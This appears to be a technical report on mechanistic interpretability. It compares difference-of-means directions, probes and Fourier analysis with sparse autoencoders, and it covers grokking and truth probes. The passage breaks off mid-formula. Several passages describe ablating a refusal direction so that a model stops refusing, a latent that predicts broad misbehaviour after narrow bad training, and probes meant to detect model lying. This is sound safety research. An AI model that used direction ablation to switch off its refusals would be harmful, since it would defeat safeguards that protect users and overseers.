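# Fast mechanistic explanations of language models achieved without sparse autoencoders

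## Background: two ways of looking inside a model, and what counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers inside it. Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can record all of these numbers, but the record alone does not explain why the model refused a request or got a sum right. Researchers look for explanations in two broad ways. Some start with a guess about what the model tracks, such as whether a request is harmful, and compare its internal state on harmful and harmless requests. Others start without a particular guess and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the internal state into a very large number of simpler parts. They then look through the parts for meaningful ones, and sometimes also make an attribution graph, which maps how the parts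 influence each other.

Starting from a guess takes far less work, and it produced several of the best-known explanations. Researchers explained some behaviours within months of the first report by subtracting one average from another, or by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. It is less clear how much the more complex tools have shortened the time from observing a behaviour to explaining it.

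### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If x is the incoming vector, the layer passes on x + a + m, where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output.

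This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along a direction may encode how strongly the concept is present.

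### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on examples that have some property and on examples that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

r = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two harmless ones produce (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

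Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer and token position, so even this method involves a small search. They chose one vector by testing, on held-out examples, how well removing each candidate switched refusal off and adding it switched refusal on.

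A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's entries:

score = w · x + b

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, w holds one weight per entry, and b is an offset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, follow the usual set-up. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt and fit w and b by logistic regression, which turns scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels. In the example above, w = (1, 1) and b = −6.5 give both harmful requests a score of 3.5 and both harmless ones −3.5. The probe separates the groups perfectly, but its direction differs from the (3, 4) that subtraction gave. A trained classifier can use anything that happens to separate its training examples, which is one reason the plain difference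 sometimes works better.

Neither method shows that the model makes any use of the direction. To find that out, researchers change activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple c of the direction:

x′ = x + c r

With c = 1, the harmless activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), which is exactly one of the harmful ones. If the model now refuses the harmless request, adding the direction is sufficient for refusal. Directional ablation instead deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

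x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For (5, 5), r̂ · x is 7, so ablation subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless activation (2, 1) ends up at the same point, so later layers receive the same activation for both requests. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, it needed the direction to refuse. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and token position, so that later layers could not restore the direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the same formula to how models represent factual truth.

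Ablation also moves the harmless activations, because their average component along r̂ is 2.2 rather than zero. It may move them to values that the model doesn't normally produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this problem and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. A change in behaviour might therefore mean only that the intervention damaged the model. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a safeguard, which is to ablate a direction that has already failed validation. If that changes behaviour as well, the effect isn't specific to the direction being tested.

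The simple methods in this report include differences of means, linear probes, principal components (the directions along which a set of activations varies most), and Fourier fits (which match activations to waves of different frequencies). None of them needs a learned dictionary of directions. Steering and ablation work on a direction from any source, including a sparse autoencoder, so their use in a study doesn't show which kind of tool found the direction.

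### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list f of strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and there are many more of them than there are entries in x. A latent is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given input. The function σ sets negative or weak strengths to zero, so that only a few latents are active at once. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

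loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the penalty grows as the SAE uses its latents more, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used this two-part objective. SAE designs differ mainly in the penalty. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths, while *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a limit that keeps only the k strongest latents active.

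The activation (5, 5) from earlier illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Strengths of 7 and 1 rebuild the activation exactly. Using only the first direction, at strength 7, gives (4.2, 5.6), a squared error of 1. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, dropping the second one lowers the total loss whenever λ is above 1. Over billions of tokens, training with this penalty favours directions that recur often enough to reduce the error by more than they add in penalties. Researchers hope that many of these directions correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

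Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The latents also come without names, and there are far too many for people to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had another language model read 40 short text snippets per latent and write a description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents. The quality of the labels is a bigger worry than the price, because descriptions based on the strongest examples tended to be too narrow, and descriptions based on a wider range of examples were sometimes too vague. The labels are also hard to check because, as Kantamneni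 and colleagues point out, nobody has a ground truth for the concepts that a language model uses.

### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computed that representation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this with a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a small number of active latents, which the paper calls features. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss is again a squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

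They then build a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens and "error" nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge between two features is therefore the source feature's activation times a connecting weight. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to its target. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions.

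The raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, which researchers label and group by similarity, largely by hand. The resulting graph is still a hypothesis, because the transcoder may produce the same output as the model through a different mechanism. Researchers then test it by suppressing or amplifying groups of features in the original model and checking whether the effects agree with the graph.

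Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give a small example in a joint review by researchers from five organisations. The model Gemma-2 (2B) received the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Its graph showed two routes that few people would have thought to look for at once: "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, and shortcuts running straight from Dallas to Austin.

However, fixing the attention patterns leaves some steps out of the graph. When a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter back to features that mark the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention. Lindsey and colleagues add that a graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt. Researchers have to compare many related prompts to find a general algorithm.

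### What each approach costs

A contrast needs labelled examples, often a few hundred, and a guess about what to look for. It takes little computation, but the limits set by the guess are harder to estimate, because adding examples won't reveal a concept that nobody thought to contrast.

A dictionary needs most of its compute and storage at the start, when it is trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight H100s, with about 20 terabytes of stored activations before compression. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, its collection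 of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues, who built the collection, describe good SAE suites as resource-intensive compared with steering vectors or probes.

These totals need careful interpretation because one group can train a dictionary that many others then use. A new investigation may start almost as quickly as a contrast would if the model already has a public dictionary, but not if it is a new model without one. The labels need checking in either case.

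### Three levels of explanation, and the lag

Philosophers of science set a fairly demanding standard for mechanistic explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, require it to identify the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them and the organisation that gives rise to the phenomenon. Redescribing the phenomenon is not enough. Many of the explanations in interpretability papers do not meet this standard, and it helps to sort their claims by level.

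At the predictive level, a direction tracks the behaviour, so researchers can tell from the activations what the model will do. Millière and Buckner compare successful probing to reading a word from the ripples made by throwing its letters into a pond. The ripples contain the information, but the pond does not use it. At the causal level, changing the direction changes the behaviour. At the algorithmic level, researchers can describe the computation, including what the model reads from its input, how it combines that information, and how the result leads to the output.

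*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reached the first two levels using only simple methods. A linear probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B, read before the model began to write, predicted with 0.87 accuracy which way it would respond. Adding the direction raised the behaviour from 0% to 86%, ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, and a random direction of equal size changed nothing. This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the direction or what the later layers do with it.

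SAE latents can provide explanations at the same two levels. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a latent whose increased activity predicted broad misbehaviour in models trained on narrowly bad data. Steering along that latent caused or reduced the misbehaviour. An attribution graph is meant to explain a model at the algorithmic level, but it covers one prompt at a time, and only interventions can confirm that the original model works as the graph shows.

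Lag is the time from the first public report of a behaviour to the first published explanation at a given level, so one behaviour can have three different lags. Suppose someone reports a behaviour in January, a probe predicts it by March, steering controls it by April, and an account of the computation appears two years later. The behaviour was explained within months only at the first two levels. Lags may also shrink for reasons unrelated to either kind of tool, such as more researchers or more freely available models.

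The question is therefore which explanations would have come later, and at which level, if SAEs and attribution graphs had never existed. A sceptic about dictionaries would say few, because researchers usually had a good idea of what to look for and could reach the causal level just as fast with a contrast followed by an intervention. A defender would say that the mechanisms nobody had guessed, and many accounts of the computation inside large models, would have come much later or not at all, because researchers can only use a contrast to test for something that somebody has already thought of.

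## Grokking: complete reverse engineering of a small network with Fourier analysis

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later, although nothing about the training has changed. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small transformers trained to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as modular addition. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 96 + 3 equals 2 modulo 97. The researchers gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn about order and size only from the examples.

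Their most dramatic run trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalising before 100,000 and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues didn't explain the delay, but they noticed two things that later mattered. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step, more than halved the amount of data the networks needed. And when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a circle.

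In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted those pairs perfectly. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%.

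### The algorithm

The network represents each number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b turns the point by a further angle wb. Adding 113 turns it through exactly k full turns, back to the same point, so sums wrap around at 113 without a separate step.

The network has the sines and cosines of the two angles but not the angles themselves, so it can't simply add them. It uses the trigonometric identities for a sum instead:

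cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and MLP neurons carry out these multiplications. Last, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them, and the last step is just a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

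A modulus of 5 is small enough to check by hand. With k = 1, each step is 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 sits at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. For 3 + 4, the identities give

cosine: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sine: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

This is the point at 144 degrees, the position of 2, which is the correct answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5. c = 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

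With a modulus of 113, one frequency is no longer enough. At k = 1 a step is only about 3 degrees, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Other frequencies have the same problem with different wrong answers. At k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle.

The network gets around this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues analysed in detail used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, all five waves score 1 and the total is 5. For an answer that is off by one, they score 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.0. Some other wrong answers come closer to 5. An answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4, and one that is off by 16 scores about 2.6. These totals count each frequency equally,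 whereas the trained network gives each its own weight.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first took a Fourier transform of the embedding, the table of vectors that the network assigns to the 113 numbers. The transform had sizeable values at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas a table with no periodic structure would have spread over all of them. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six. The attention patterns and the neurons' activations also varied periodically with the inputs.

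Next they examined the matrix of weights that turns the 512 neurons into 113 scores. With a matrix of this size, the scores can depend on up to 113 independent directions in the neurons' activations. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to approximate the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. If the network uses the algorithm, the activations along these directions should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These two functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

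The third line of evidence came from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The network therefore handles each frequency mostly in its own group of neurons.

The researchers used ablation to test whether the network relied on the five key frequencies. Performance fell to chance when they removed these frequencies from the scores, and the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by 70% when they removed everything else. The second result is especially convincing, because removing something the network needed would have raised the loss. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, responded to both ablations in the same way, although each used its own three or four frequencies.

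Taken together, the tests connect each step of the algorithm to particular weights and activations, which makes this an explanation at the algorithmic level.

### Watching the algorithm form during training

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues study what underlies the sudden jump in accuracy. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the accuracy on new examples stays flat. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the scores. It stays low if the network has memorised those pairs, and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for them.

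These measures divided the training run into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was replacing memorised answers with computed ones.
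- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss dropped suddenly, and so did the total size of the weights. Weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution, which had been distorting the answers to new pairs.

So the network had already built the algorithm before test accuracy jumped. Test accuracy alone showed no sign of the algorithm forming for thousands of epochs.

The measures are of limited use for warning of the jump in advance. They depend on the key frequencies, which researchers learn from the finished network, although Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) introduces the Fourier fraction, another measure, which doesn't need the key frequencies. It is the share of the variation in a network's hidden features that depends only on the sum a + b, so using it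 still requires knowing that the sum is what matters. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### The "pizza" algorithm

The first complication was that similar networks can add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the algorithm above the "clock" and described an alternative, the "pizza". Of two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, the one with ordinary attention used the clock, while the one with attention fixed at a constant value used the pizza.

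Both algorithms start with numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, while the pizza algorithm averages the points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The algorithm is named after the slices these lines cut the circle into. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the two by the output of the attention layer, which is a plain sum of the two embeddings in a pizza network, whereas a clock network has to multiply parts of them together. Attention can do this multiplication. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which are easy to build from the neurons' activation function (a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero).

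The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it depends on how far apart the inputs are. The sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2 modulo 5, but the pizza algorithm separates the right answer from the wrong ones much less clearly for 0 + 2:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
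|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either sum | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Pizza, 3 + 4 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Pizza, 0 + 2 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

The pizza algorithm fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with just one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

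To tell the algorithms apart, they isolated three of this network's circles in turn and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise, so variance explained is most informative when there is a rival formula to compare.

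Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As they increased the attention strength, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Nanda and colleagues had found some version of their algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, but they had tried far fewer settings.

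*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy. The paper found that most first-layer neurons in both kinds of network follow a single wave. Each of these neurons is active only for a set of numbers close together on the circle for its frequency. Each set contains the right answer and many wrong ones, but neurons with different frequencies pick out different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them.

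The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The paper also proves that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, its formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer 0.6 or more ahead of every other answer. Nanda and colleagues' network uses a similar number of frequencies, five.

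If McCracken and colleagues are right, the disagreement was partly about how much detail an explanation should include. The clock and pizza algorithms multiply and average in different places, which matters more for editing a particular network than for understanding how networks solve the task in general.

### A dispute over other operations

A second complication arose when researchers studied operations other than addition. The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule, satisfying certain conditions, for combining any two elements. Another group is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

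Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to all finite groups. The network represents each element by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The score for a candidate c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c. It is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which matches the clock algorithm. In a network trained on the reorderings of five objects, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%.

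Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits built from cosets, which are sets of related elements, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. In their account, the network determines which cosets contain the answer, without matrix multiplication. Power and colleagues' plots from 2022 had hinted at this by showing reorderings clustered by coset.

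Both teams had closely examined weights and activations and believed they had reverse-engineered the networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to settle the disagreement with a stricter test. It turns each explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation should allow a proof that is shorter than checking every input but still guarantees an accuracy close to the real one. The paper's own account, which tries to reconcile the other two, gave shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than either. McCracken and colleagues side with the coset account, since their overlapping sets are a looser version of cosets.

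This dispute should lower confidence in explanations that rest on a good fit and a successful ablation. Chughtai and colleagues had both, but other researchers still found a different algorithm. Ablation can show that a network depends on a certain subspace of its activations, but more than one computation could use the same subspace.

### Why training produces waves

None of this work explained why training leads to sines and cosines. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) later did so with a theory of how small networks learn features during training. The theory correctly predicted that neurons learning modular addition would group by frequency while their phases (the points at which their waves start) spread out.

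*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account for a network with one hidden layer. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. During training every frequency grows, and it grows faster if it started out stronger and if its phases in the neuron's input and output weights were already close to matching. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so one frequency soon dominates. The paper compares the starting weights to lottery tickets. Their influence on which frequency dominates would explain why networks trained from different starting points end up with different key frequencies.

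They also show that each neuron outputs the right wave plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase, and that most of this noise cancels across many neurons with evenly spread phases. If the neurons square their inputs, what remains can be calculated exactly. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the right answer 7 scores 10.5 in suitable units, 6 and 8 score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. The false peaks at 6 and 8 come from doubling each input, and they never score higher than the right answer.

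The theory predicts that only the symmetric part of the activation function matters, the part that treats x and −x alike. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value or the square, but accuracy fell to 3.6% with the cube, which has no symmetric part. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of ReLU neurons with random phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

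The cause of the delay is still disputed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued, without using Fourier analysis, that training loss and test loss depend differently on the overall size of the weights, so a network can fit its training data at a size where it generalises badly. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

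Papers disagree most about the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, such as randomly switching off neurons during training. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the delay, and reports that delays in modular addition follow this rule. Weight decay is also central to the account by He and colleagues, because it removes the frequencies that lost the competition. But Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay can occur without it. Weight decay probably controls the delay in many networks without being necessary for it.

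"Explaining grokking" therefore covers both what a network computes and why it generalises so late. By 2023, researchers had answered the first question for one network, but in October 2026 they were still arguing about the second.

### How much credit simple methods deserve

Nanda and colleagues explained the network at the algorithmic level using Fourier transforms, curve fitting and ablation, without training a sparse autoencoder or drawing an attribution graph. A full account of a computation therefore does not require a learned dictionary, at least in a network this small.

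The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The researchers knew what function the network computed, and they could run it on all 12,769 inputs. The network had only one layer and was trained on one task. Even so, they say the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this task. A language model does many things at once, and for most of them nobody can write down the correct output as a formula.

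The case also gives little support to the difference of means, the simplest method in this report. If the researchers had used it to contrast pairs that sum to 5 with all other pairs, they would have found a direction that helps predict the answer 5 but mixes all five frequencies together. They would have seen no hint of circles or trigonometric identities in it. Fourier analysis takes just as little compute, but to think of using it, the researchers needed the mathematical expertise to guess the form of the whole computation, rather than just a concept to contrast.

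The clue behind the guess came from looking at plots. Power and colleagues had already published one with the numbers in a circle, and Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed early in the project that the network's activations were periodic. Someone who knew Fourier analysis recognised what these patterns meant.

Later researchers could start from that guess. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a network trained on a more complicated task that includes modular addition. One neuron in the network almost perfectly matched the wave that earlier theory predicted for frequency 11. Fourier features also appear in pretrained language models, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that is used both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

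## Truth: probes, transfer tests and interventions

Nanda and colleagues knew the function their model computed, but researchers who study a full language model rarely do, so they usually start from a concept. Truth was an obvious concept to try because models sometimes produce statements that they appear to represent as false, and a probe that read truth from the activations could flag those statements.

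### Early probes and the word "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The dataset had about 6,000 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. After training on five topics, the classifier still did well on the sixth, which suggested that the model represented truth similarly across topics.

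Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A linear probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

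The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the answers is true. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, because it equals 0.25 in that case but only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could separate each pair by its last word.

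Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own (calibrated) answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But on GPT-J, the only model tested of the type behind current chatbots, CCS reached just 61.7%.

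In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on other topics, correctly labelled 82.6% of a set of scientific facts. When they negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 52.6%.

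CCS did little better than chance on statements paired with their negations, with 50% to 57% accuracy. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04. Each pair contains one sentence of each kind, so a probe that only detects the word "not" is both consistent and confident, and gets a low loss without tracking truth. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't for these sentences.

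Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that better data would fully solve the problem. Most statements that researchers can label with confidence are commonly believed and appear in textbooks, so a probe might track either of those properties instead of truth. Consistency doesn't rule out these properties, because the probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

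### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

A few months later, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested Llama 2 models on data designed to separate truth from the properties most easily confused with it. Each dataset used one template and one topic. One used "The city of [city] is in [country]", and another used "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Other datasets compared two numbers, negated the city and translation statements, or joined two statements with "and" or "or". The facts were simple enough that the models had almost certainly learned them.

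A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect probability, since a language model learns to predict likely text and true statements are often likely. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that the largest model assigned to it was 0.95 for the Spanish translations. It was −0.89 for the negated translations, because a model still predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A direction from this dataset should capture likelihood without truth.

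"The Geometry of Truth" used patching to find where a language model might store whether a statement is true. It first saved the model's activations on a prompt that ended with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. It then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replaced one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The second group is a plausible place for the model to store the claim's truth, because by then it has read the whole claim but hasn't yet reached the request for a label. The rest of the study used activations from this group.

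Marks and Tegmark next plotted these activations along their first two principal components, which are computed without the labels. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate clusters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while the 70-billion-parameter model separated both sets in the same direction. They concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

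Probes transferred well between datasets in the two larger models. Every type of probe trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two datasets share almost no words. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have picked up something beyond likelihood.

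The final test was an intervention. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled translations and then a third without a label. While the model read the third, they added a direction to the activations at the end of the statement (to make a false claim look true) or subtracted it (to make a true claim look false). They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements,

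NIE = (PD for false statements after the intervention − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

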